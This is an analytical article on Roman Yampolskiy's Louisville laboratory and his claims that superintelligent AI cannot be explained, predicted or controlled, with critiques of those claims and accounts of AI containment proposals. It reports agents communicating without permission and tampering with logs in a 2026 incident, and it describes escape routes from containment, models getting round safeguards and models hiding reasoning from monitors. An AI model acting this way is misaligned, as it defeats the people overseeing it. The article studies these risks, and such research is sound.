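# Roman Yampolskiy's Cyber Security Laboratory at the University of Louisville and its work on AI safety

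## The laboratory, its director and what it publishes

The Cyber Security Laboratory is part of the Speed School of Engineering at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy founded it in 2008, the year he joined the university. He began by working on computer security, but the laboratory is known mainly for his writing on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In papers, books and talks, he argues that people could not control an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and that nobody should build one without a proof that people could control it.

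Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most of them. Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as driving a car or developing a drug. In UofL News's *Q&A* (2024), an interview with the university's news service, Yampolskiy explained his worry by comparing AI with a hammer. A person can use a hammer to build a house or kill someone, and the choice is entirely theirs. Software that makes its own decisions and modifies itself is an agent rather than a tool in that sense, he said, and it may do something its users never agreed to.

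Yampolskiy defines the AI control problem as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he pointed out that nobody had formally proved that the problem can be solved. The lack of such a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable, which would take an impossibility result, meaning a proof from stated assumptions that no method can solve it.

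### Who works there, and who pays

Yampolskiy probably still directs the laboratory. Some biographical accounts say that he directed it for a number of years, which suggests that he has stopped, but the department's newsletter for spring 2025, the University of Louisville's *CSE Bytes* (2025), names him as director. His faculty page also calls him the laboratory's "founding and current director", but it is weaker evidence because it still presents a volume from 2018 as his newest book. The publisher's biography for Yampolskiy (2024), *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, names him as director too, but its wording is so close to the faculty page's that it hardly counts as a separate source.

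The public record does not show how many people have worked in the laboratory at any time. The faculty page lists no members or projects. A profile of Yampolskiy on bepress, a hosting service for academic work, mentions an award to one of his master's students in 2012 and a second place for best student paper in 2015. It also lists the courses he has taught, including artificial intelligence and introductory programming in C.

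Other groups in the same department are better documented. The newsletter *CSE Bytes* describes a $58,865 subcontract from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to Long Nguyen's TING Lab, for a project that detects emergencies from social media posts. Wei Zhang, who chairs the department, leads a cybersecurity scholarship programme that brought Louisville $2.2 million of NSF money. The whole department spent nearly $3 million on research in the 2024 fiscal year. The newsletter's article on Yampolskiy is about a book. The university also teaches information security through other programmes, including one for business students, so not everything at Louisville with "cyber" in its name is the laboratory's work.

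Yampolskiy himself is the main source on his funding. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, he named his funders as the NSF, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, EA Ventures (a funding project from the effective altruism movement) and FLI. The statement, on FLI's *Roman Yampolskiy* page, includes no amounts or dates. Yampolskiy also did not say which grants paid for AI safety and which for his work on security and biometrics, so the list cannot show that a government agency ever backed the argument about superintelligence.

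Several of Yampolskiy's co-authors on AI safety come from outside Louisville. Kaj Sotala was affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, when he wrote with Yampolskiy. Joshua Fox was affiliated with the same organisation when it was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In practice, the laboratory's work on AI safety is what Yampolskiy has written, alone or with colleagues elsewhere. This doesn't count against the arguments, but attributing them to the laboratory gives them no support independent of him.

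### From poker bots to superintelligence

Yampolskiy was born in Riga in 1979 and studied computer science in New York State, first at Monroe Community College, then at the Rochester Institute of Technology and finally at the University at Buffalo, where an NSF fellowship supported his doctorate. His 2008 thesis dealt with intrusion detection and behavioural biometrics, which identify people by how they act, such as the rhythm of their typing, rather than by physical traits such as fingerprints. A card player's habits of betting and folding also make up a profile, and play that departs from it suggests that another person or a program is playing instead.

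Online casinos had an interest in this because automated players (bots) were a common nuisance. Yampolskiy developed algorithms to detect them. According to his list of honours, the Center for Gaming Research in Las Vegas profiled the dissertation in 2009. He became an assistant professor at the Speed School in August 2008, according to SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, and later gained tenure as an associate professor.

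Yampolskiy told UofL News that he changed subject because the bots were only going to get better, and detecting and restraining them would matter a great deal once AI made real progress. He said this sixteen years after his doctorate, so hindsight may have shaped his account, but the dates fit it. He became a fellow of MIRI in 2010, gave his first paper on AI safety engineering in 2011 and became a research adviser to MIRI in 2012, a post he had left by the time his 2024 book appeared. He recalled that the subject had no funding, journals or conferences in those years.

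Yampolskiy kept working on security alongside AI safety. A publication list headed *Roman V. Yampolskiy* includes papers from 2015 on factoring large integers and on the discrete logarithm problem, two mathematical tasks whose difficulty protects widely used encryption, and another on hiding colour images in DNA sequences. Preprints on self-improving software and on how AI might become dangerous appeared the same year. In June 2026 Darkstrike (2026), a cybersecurity company that works on the control and governance of AI, announced that Yampolskiy had joined it as an adviser.

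### Did he coin "AI safety"?

The university says that Yampolskiy "coined the term 'AI safety' in a 2011 publication". The Lifeboat Foundation, which gave him a prize, identifies the publication as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* in its award notice, *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025). Yampolskiy presented the paper at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, Greece. The eight-page paper appears under different years because the proceedings came out later, in a Springer volume edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller (Yampolskiy, 2013).

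In the paper, Yampolskiy argued against machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines. In the abstract, he called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights, and proposed "a new science of safety engineering" instead. He ended the abstract by challenging other scientists to develop intelligent systems that can prove they are safe even under recursive self-improvement, that is, while they repeatedly rewrite themselves to become more capable. The next paper in the volume, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), reviewed other people's proposals for handling the paradox that people fear superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

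In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox repeated the case against machine ethics but changed the challenge to building systems with human-friendly values. They counted constraints on an AI's behaviour among the misguided approaches. By 2022 Yampolskiy was arguing that nobody could fully control advanced AI. He had come to think it impossible to complete the engineering task he set in his 2011 paper, which the university cites as the start of a field.

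The phrase "AI safety" is older. On 11 May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent a message titled "Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis" to two internet mailing lists on advanced AI, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. Hibbard (2003) used the phrase three times, first in the sentence "I never claimed that AI safety is a sure thing." He meant roughly what people mean by it now. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether to secure an AI's good behaviour through the values it learns or through control of its reasoning, and over whether governments should regulate the matter. Hibbard had started the exchange two days earlier with his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which called for a public movement to force companies and governments to build AI that protects everyone's interests.

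Taken literally, the university's statement is wrong by at least eight years. Hibbard may not have been first either. He used the phrase without defining it or drawing attention to it, which suggests he expected readers to understand it as two ordinary words. Yampolskiy can fairly claim only that he put the words into the title of an academic paper, as part of a name for an engineering discipline he wanted others to take up, when few computer scientists with university posts were writing on the subject.

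Yampolskiy did not start the field of AI safety. The history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the beginning of formal work on AI existential safety to the 2000s, and its account of that period deals mainly with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Yampolskiy has himself credited others with concrete work on safe agents as far back as 1998. People do widely credit him with the term "AI safety", as Closer To Truth's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a profile for a series of interviews on science and philosophy, says, but it is unclear whether the term spread through his work at Louisville. The essay *Alignment and safety part one* dates its adoption to around 2015. The essay's author, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, thinks people worried about human extinction adopted the term to make their concern respectable, because it also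 covered everyday problems such as self-driving car crashes.

### Books, papers and talks

Yampolskiy's first books dealt with optical character recognition, computer security and the use of game strategy as a biometric. He began publishing books on advanced AI in 2015.

| Year | Title | Kind of book |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* | Written by Yampolskiy alone |
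| 2017 | *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey* | Edited volume, with Yampolskiy as a co-editor |
| 2018 | *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* | Edited volume |
| 2024 | *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* | Written by Yampolskiy alone |
| 2025 | *Considerations on the AI Endgame* | Written with Soenke Ziesche |

Catalogues sometimes date the 2015 and 2018 books a year later. The 2018 volume collects other people's work rather than the laboratory's findings. The chapters described in *Book review*, a reader's summary, include a paper on the basic drives that any sufficiently advanced AI would have, such as self-protection, and a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler for buying time and using very capable AI to help solve safety problems. Drexler's proposal assumes that safety research can succeed, which is in tension with what Yampolskiy, the volume's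 editor, has argued since.

The 2024 book is the fullest statement of Yampolskiy's position. It has 264 pages and thirteen chapters, including one each on unpredictability, unverifiability and uncontrollability, and later ones on accidents, consciousness and scepticism about AI risk. The chapter on uncontrollability is on the same subject as his 2022 article, so the two are not independent cases for the claim. *Considerations on the AI Endgame* is broader, covering the welfare of AI systems, AI and religion, and *ikigai*, a Japanese term for what makes a life worth living. Yampolskiy uses the term for the danger that people will have nothing left to contribute once machines do everything better.

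His papers have had very different amounts of checking, and the journal articles have had the most formal kind. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) surveyed others' proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. *Physica Scripta*, a journal associated with the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, received the manuscript in April 2014 and accepted it that November. The 2022 article on controllability went from receipt to acceptance in 22 days. Quick acceptance does not show that a paper is weak, but it gives little reassurance that referees tested every step of the argument for so large a claim.

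Conference papers come next, including the 2011 paper and a 2016 paper on containing AGI, followed by preprints, which authors post online without waiting for review. Some preprints were later published, such as a classification of the pathways to dangerous AI, which was a preprint in 2015 and a conference paper in 2016. For others, such as the 2018 proposal with Michaël Trazzi to make AI safer by deliberately limiting its abilities, readers usually cite the preprint.

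Yampolskiy's publication count is over 100 on his faculty page, over 200 according to the Lifeboat Foundation, and "hundreds of peer-reviewed papers" in his statement for FLI. None of these figures separates work on AI safety from work on biometrics and cryptography.

Talks and interviews make up the rest of the output and reach by far the largest audience. Yampolskiy told FLI that he had given more than 100 public talks and hundreds of interviews on AI safety. He has since appeared on the podcasts of Lex Fridman, Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett, where claims are not peer-reviewed before release. He gave his best-known estimate of the chance of human extinction on Fridman's podcast in 2024.

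## The argument that advanced AI cannot be explained, predicted or controlled

In 2019, Yampolskiy posted two short preprints arguing that people could not fully understand or predict the decisions of a superintelligence. In a much longer preprint in 2020, he argued that nobody could fully control it either. He presented the main claims as impossibility results, so each has to follow from its stated assumptions. Several follow only in a form too weak to support his argument.

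### Accurate explanations and understandable ones

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a bank that uses a neural network to approve or refuse mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. A neural network is a program that learns from data by adjusting a large set of numerical weights. If the bank gives an applicant all hundred facts and every weight, the explanation is accurate but useless to the applicant. If it names only the one or two most important facts, the applicant can follow the explanation, but at least 98 other facts also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them.

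Unexplainability is Yampolskiy's claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and simpler than the system. Incomprehensibility is his claim that, for some decisions, people cannot fully understand a completely accurate explanation.

Yampolskiy supported his claim that advanced AI cannot be explained by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which makes a file smaller without losing information. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. A method that shortened every string of N digits would turn at least two of them into the same shorter string, and nobody could tell which one it came from. A computer can encode any AI decision, with the data and model behind it, as a string of binary digits. He concluded that some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the system.

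The arithmetic is right, but it concerns all possible strings and doesn't show that any real AI's decision is among those that nobody can shorten. The argument also sets too high a standard for explanations. Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what would have changed the result, and "You would have got the loan with £5,000 more income" can be entirely true without describing the network. Yampolskiy considered an AI that makes only decisions it can explain. He rejected the idea because such an AI would sometimes have to pass up the best decision, but a bank or a regulator might gladly accept that.

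He argued for incomprehensibility by treating an ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision is correct. For example, a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some proofs are too long or too complex for anyone to follow, so some explanations would be too. He also argued that because nobody has ever tested above an IQ of 250, a concept that requires more than that is beyond everyone. No scale rates concepts by the IQ they require, but the general point is plausible. Adults give a five-year-old a simplified account of where babies come from, and a superintelligence might have to simplify its explanations for adults in the same way.

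It is less clear that this rules out safety. People can rely on a proof they cannot follow if a simple, well-tested program has checked it. Explanations that nobody can check are more worrying, and Yampolskiy warned that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to each listener's limits.

### Predicting a smarter agent

Unpredictability is the claim that a less intelligent agent cannot foresee every specific action of a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy (2019) offered a short proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI*. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

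Yampolskiy argued that no one can precisely and consistently predict an advanced AI's specific actions, even if they know its final goal, but that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what it would play on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can likewise expect a master to beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. Yampolskiy quoted a description of "Vingean uncertainty", named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in which observers become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the final outcome as the program becomes more intelligent.

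The proof has a gap at the step from predicting decisions to being equally intelligent. A person could learn a program's next decision by running a second copy on the same inputs, without becoming any more intelligent. More importantly, safety seldom depends on knowing every action. The programmers of a chess computer can know that it will never make an illegal move without knowing which legal move it will choose. The useful predictions about an AI may similarly be that it will stay within certain bounds.

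Yampolskiy's better argument for worrying about the details was that there are many ways to reach any goal and most have harmful side effects. Someone who knows what outcome a system will reach may therefore still not know whether it will get there safely. This is a good reason to want more than a forecast of the outcome, but it doesn't establish that nobody could ever predict a system's actions in enough detail to know whether they are safe.

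### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) analysed what he considered the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He reasoned that people who could control such a system could also control anything weaker, and that technical progress would eventually force them to face it. But a proof that nobody can control it would leave open whether people can control weaker systems. He accepted that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and he left the cases in between for future work.

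He then distinguished four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls over at the first rest stop |
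| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Yampolskiy claims that superintelligence is uncontrollable, meaning that no method can keep it both safe and under human control. In the 2022 journal version of his paper, he set out to prove that none of the four types of control guarantees both.

His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, which violates the order, and if it disobeys, it also violates the order. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from the self-referential sentence that the logician Kurt Gödel used to show that some mathematical statements have no proof. He noted that an order to draw a four-sided triangle is different because it is merely impossible to carry out.

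This proof does show that no agent can obey every order that can be put into words, but it does not depend on the agent's intelligence. Yampolskiy named Apple's assistant Siri as an example of the explicit control that people already have, yet Siri could not obey the same order either. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledged in *Impossibility Results in AI* that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person's attempts at self-control.

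People control a machine, in the ordinary sense, if they can stop it or change its course when they need to. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI safety, uses a similar test, based on whether people can halt, constrain or redirect a system when its default behaviour is unsafe. A car that ignores "Disobey!" and brakes on "Stop!" passes this test. Similarly, an officer who shouts "Disobey!" at a soldier has given a meaningless order but has not lost command. The "Disobey!" paradox shows neither of the two things that Yudkowsky, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, said a real impossibility proof would need to show. These are that an AI cannot rewrite itself many times while keeping its aims knowably stable, and that nobody can reliably tie its decisions to the results its programmers intended.

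Yampolskiy's practical objection to explicit control is stronger. An AI that obeys orders literally is dangerous when an order is careless, such as telling a car to stop while it is on a motorway, and more dangerous when the person giving the order is malicious.

Yampolskiy argued against delegated control using the example of Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". He said this improved humanity might have such different values from present humanity that serving it would mean overriding or replacing the people who exist now. He also argued that an adviser with superior values must have different values, since otherwise its advice would be of no use.

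That last step is weak. A doctor who wants exactly what the patient wants is still useful, because the doctor knows more medicine. People who delegate every decision are, almost by definition, no longer in control, but it doesn't follow that they are unsafe. Yampolskiy pointed out that babies are better off with parents, although the babies are not in charge, and he conceded that losing control to an AI need not mean catastrophe.

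Yampolskiy gave no separate proof against implicit and aligned control, which he called intermediates between the two extremes, each trading some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that nothing supported the claim that no intermediate could work. This gap is serious because researchers mostly work on alignment. Yampolskiy did offer reasons for doubt, including that people's values conflict and that an AI that shared them might be as unsafe as a typical person. Brcic and Yampolskiy nevertheless treated the status of implicit, aligned and delegated control as a matter for further research.

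Another argument in the paper is that any mechanism for controlling a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, so people would need one controlled superintelligence before they could build another, and so on without end. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter agreed that control might be nearly impossible if a far more intelligent system were trying to escape it, but added that people have the advantage of designing the system and choosing its goals. The argument therefore assumes that the designers have already failed to give the system goals compatible with human control, which may well happen but needs separate evidence.

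### From unsolvable parts to an unsolvable whole

Linda Linsefors commented that the summary by von Wendt and Ellen featured some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its review of impossibility results from other disciplines. Yampolskiy drew on 13 fields, from control theory to astronomy. The review relies on the principle that a problem is unsolvable if solving it requires solving a part that nobody can solve. The principle is sound, but for each result he has to show that controlling AI requires solving the unsolvable part.

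An impossibility theorem often doesn't show that people cannot control AI. One theorem on fairness concerns software that sorts people into categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. Unless the software makes no errors or the groups have identical underlying rates, it cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error across groups and also give positive verdicts that are correct equally often for each group. People can still switch off software that fails one of these tests. The physicist David Wolpert proved that no two distinguishable devices can control each other, but people can control an AI without it controlling them.

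The good regulator theorem looks more relevant. Yampolskiy took it to mean that a controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, and he argued that people could not model a superintelligence. But Brcic and Yampolskiy noted that the theorem covers only optimal control, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

Rice's theorem of 1953 is the hardest result to dismiss. It builds on the halting problem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice extended this to every non-trivial property of programs' behaviour, including safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. Someone could then write a program that runs a second program and does harm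 only after the second one has finished. By determining whether the first program does harm, the checker would also determine whether the second ever stops, which no procedure can do for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence would include every program that a general-purpose computer can run.

After a journal published the paper in 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied that year with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which argues that the theorem concerns a procedure for checking all programs, while engineers need to check particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Researchers have verified that an operating system does what its specification requires, and a program that only prints "I am not dangerous"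 is easy to predict. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The centre accepted that complex AI might still be unpredictable in practice and that this could be a great source of risk.

Yampolskiy wrote that safety researchers are "correct" that they can design a particular AI with the properties they want, and conceded that Alfonseca and colleagues had proved their result only for arbitrary programs. But he argued that someone else would probably build the first AGI. He estimated that about 1% of researchers work on safety, since a leading machine learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. If each safety researcher were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that the first AGI would come from them would be about 9%, leaving 91% for what he called an arbitrary AI.

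Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI, and the estimate shifts the argument from what is possible to what is likely. Even a team with no interest in safety would build one particular program, and Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying it. Verification might still be very hard, particularly if the program was a neural network not designed for it.

The possibility of self-modification makes the problem harder. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Yampolskiy's reasoning in a podcast interview. One premise is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment. A proof about the original code would then not cover everything the system runs. Developers could forbid such changes, but Yampolskiy asserts, without proof, that an AI restricted in this way could not outperform an unrestricted one.

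Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is the best guide to how much in this literature has a proof. They sorted the results by mechanism into five groups:

- **Deduction** covers limits on what anyone can prove or decide, such as Rice's theorem.
- **Induction** covers limits on what anyone can infer from finite experience.
- **Indistinguishability** covers cases in which different causes produce the same data, so that no amount of data can separate them.
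- **Tradeoffs** are conflicts between desirable properties, such as the three measures of fairness.
- **Intractability** covers tasks that are possible in principle but need too much time, memory or other resources.

They also marked each result as proven, not proven or not rigorously proven. Eight are marked "not proven". Besides unexplainability and incomprehensibility, these include the claim that people cannot reliably switch off an intelligent agent, the thesis that no set of rules can capture morality, and Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. They marked Yampolskiy's own main claims as follows.

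| Claim | Mark in the survey | Gap or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplainability | Not proven | Treats an explanation as a proof |
| Incomprehensibility | Not proven in Yampolskiy's version | Another author proved a version that defines comprehension as producing proofs about a system |
| Unpredictability | Proven, but not rigorously | Leaves "superhuman" undefined |
| Uncontrollability | Proven, but not rigorously | Holds only "under degenerate conditions", meaning paradoxical orders |

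Yampolskiy deserves credit for putting his name to this assessment. The journal version of the controllability paper, published the following year, still included the paradox as a proof.

### Tests of current models

If the theorems do not settle the question, it matters how well people can inspect and restrain real systems. Developers often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

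One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could only do this for problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. A model's written reasoning may therefore leave out much of how it reached an answer, which is the sort of incomplete explanation Yampolskiy had in mind.

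Testing also has limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the problems with checking only a finished model just before release. Safeguards have improved. The British government announced in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested.

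This evidence fits Yampolskiy's prediction that every safety mechanism will turn out to have a flaw, but it covers only present models and methods. Failed safeguards cannot prove that a better one is impossible. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. The improvement in safeguards does not refute Yampolskiy either, because he never denied that people could make AI safer.

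### How safe, and who has to prove it

Yampolskiy's standard is 100% safety. Where extinction is possible, he wrote, "there is no such thing as partial safety". His own review of engineering makes clear that nothing people have built meets that standard, so failing to meet it does not set AI apart from lifts or aircraft. His reason for applying it to superintelligence is that people can recover from most accidents and learn from them, but not from extinction.

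The length of time also matters. If a system had a constant 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand years would be about 63%. If that annual risk halved every year, the total chance would never reach 0.2%. A small risk therefore makes a catastrophe almost certain in the long run only if it stays above some minimum, and none of the impossibility results shows that it must.

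Yampolskiy also described a compromise in which people give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control. He wrote that such a system could be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk. This position is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety does not exist. People would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a proof that the risk can never be exactly zero doesn't help them much.

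Yampolskiy placed the burden of proof on anyone who says the control problem is solvable, and wrote that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively disprove his findings. But a critic can rebut his argument by showing that one step doesn't follow, although this leaves open whether his conclusion is true. Yudkowsky objected, in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a claim of impossibility covers every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, argued that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, and that early failures are therefore weak evidence of how hard the problem is.

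Yampolskiy replied that people who expect control to succeed had offered only opinions. This is largely fair. The researcher Tobias Baumann, for instance, used his judgement to estimate the chance of successful alignment at 90%, or 80% after allowing for other people's views.

Anyone who claims that control is impossible needs to prove it, and Yampolskiy has not done so for superintelligence in the ordinary sense of control. A company that wants to build a superintelligence should give everyone else good evidence that it can control the system, and the lack of such evidence is a reason not to build it even if the problem has a solution. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and no penalty for failing. Christiano thought even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would make it easier for everyone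 to agree not to build dangerous systems.

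## Confining AI and recording its failures

Even if nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence, people may be able to restrict one while they study it. AI boxing, or confinement, means running an AI in an environment that limits its effects on the outside world. Yampolskiy worked on boxing for years before he published his argument that control is impossible, and he presented boxing as a temporary measure from the start. He also collected examples of AI failures and used them to predict what more capable systems would do.

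### One bit at a time

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to stop a program from leaking the information its users give it. Yampolskiy (2011, in a journal issue dated 2012) adapted the problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested a "leakproof" version of the singularity, the point at which machines overtake people in intelligence. Chalmers wanted to keep AI systems in simulated worlds until people understood how they behaved. In Yampolskiy's version of the confinement problem, the AI must not exchange any information with the outside world without authorisation from the people in charge, because a superintelligence's messages could themselves be dangerous.

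His main restriction was on what people may ask. An AI could use its answer to an open-ended question to manipulate the reader, so he proposed "safe questions", which have only a few possible answers and which people could eventually answer themselves. For example, a scientist might have two potential cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work and each take three years to develop and test. The scientist could ask the AI which to try first. If the AI chooses badly, the cure arrives three years late, but that could have happened without the AI. The answer is only one bit of information, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

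If exactly one of the cures works, a coin toss picks the wrong one half the time, so an honest answer saves a year and a half on average. Yampolskiy suggested that a group of experts check each question beforehand. Only unintelligent programs that could not release the AI would interact with it directly.

The protocol is most convincing for a single question. A thousand yes-or-no questions would yield 1,000 bits, enough for about 140 characters of text. An AI that chose badly every time could also ruin a research programme, even though each answer looked like bad luck. And people who had received useful answers would be tempted to relax the rules. Slides by the researcher James Babcock on MIRI's website describe the proposal as the strictest possible policy and list it under "Some Expensive Strategies".

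Yampolskiy thought that secure long-term confinement was unlikely and hoped his protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Alfonseca and colleagues later argued from computability theory that total containment is impossible in principle.

### What a container needs

Yes-or-no answers are not much use to a team that needs to find out whether its AGI works properly. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, started from the assumption that careful developers would test an AGI extensively before using it, and that the testing might itself be dangerous. They considered earlier proposals too burdensome and set out six requirements for a container:

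- People control every channel between the AGI and the outside world.
- The AGI cannot alter the logs of what it did.
- Tripwires detect dangerous behaviour.
- Researchers can reproduce a test.
- Researchers can reset the AGI to an earlier state.
- Each test stays isolated from the others.

Most of these requirements protect not only the outside world but also the test results, which the 2011 protocol hardly considered. An AGI that could edit its logs might pass every safety test without being safe. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warned in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that disconnecting a computer from the internet is not enough, because it does not protect the tests or the monitoring.

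The guidelines describe containment as a tool for developing AGIs with more lasting safety properties, such as helping their creators find and fix faults. They distinguish light, medium and heavy containment, and reserve tightly restricted communication for the heavy kind, which is sensible because researchers may disable parts of a container that get in their way. A contained AGI might escape by exploiting flaws in the surrounding software or by manipulating people. Every major product for isolating programs that the three examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, so they recommended combining several dissimilar mechanisms so that no single flaw would defeat the container. They expected cybersecurity methods to reduce the risk of escape substantially, but acknowledged that almost nobody had yet worked on applying them.

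### Limiting the system itself

A container restricts what an AI can reach without limiting its abilities. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed limiting an AGI's abilities so that it would be no more capable than an average person. They use "artificial stupidity" to mean deliberately limiting an AI to human performance on a task. Video game programmers already do this, for example by making computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot to show the player where the attack is coming from.

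They estimated that the brain stores at most 10^15 bits and performs at most 10^17 operations a second. They recommended much tighter limits for an AGI, because software might use its resources more efficiently than a brain. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the AGI could then hold nearly all the text of English Wikipedia, which was about 12 gigabytes compressed. They also wanted to slow the AGI's decisions, give it a very small working memory and prevent it from rewriting its own code.

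They also suggested building human biases into an AGI. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was meant to stop it from successfully planning a takeover. The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice about them, was meant to make it behave just as well when nobody was watching.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy tested none of this, and some of the biases could make matters worse. People start wars whose difficulty they underestimate, and an AGI that attempted a takeover and failed could still do a great deal of harm. Confirmation bias, which they included because it would strengthen an AGI's belief that helping people is useful, would strengthen a harmful belief just as well.

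They acknowledged that an AGI might be impossible under such heavy constraints, and that nobody could turn this design into a safe superintelligence. They did not discuss the commercial problem that a developer who ignored the limits would have a more useful product.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate restricted environments had communicated without permission, and that agents also tried to tamper with logs.

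The incident supports the requirements for isolated tests and intact logs that Babcock and his colleagues set out ten years earlier. It also suggests that containment may fail well before anyone builds the kind of superintelligence Yampolskiy had in mind, and so may gain less time than he hoped. But the incident doesn't show that a stricter container would have failed.

The protocol of safe questions would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but also made the work impossible, because an agent has to act as well as answer questions. Limits on memory and speed apply to one system at a time, so a thousand limited agents can still accomplish together what one could not alone. Trazzi and Yampolskiy mentioned this possibility, which Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, but did not propose limiting the number of copies.

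### How an AI becomes dangerous

Developers can prepare better if they know how an AI might become dangerous. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts these pathways by cause and by whether they occur before or after deployment (the AI's release for use). The examples in this grid are his.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone designs an AI to commit crimes | A hacker reverses an AI's goal |
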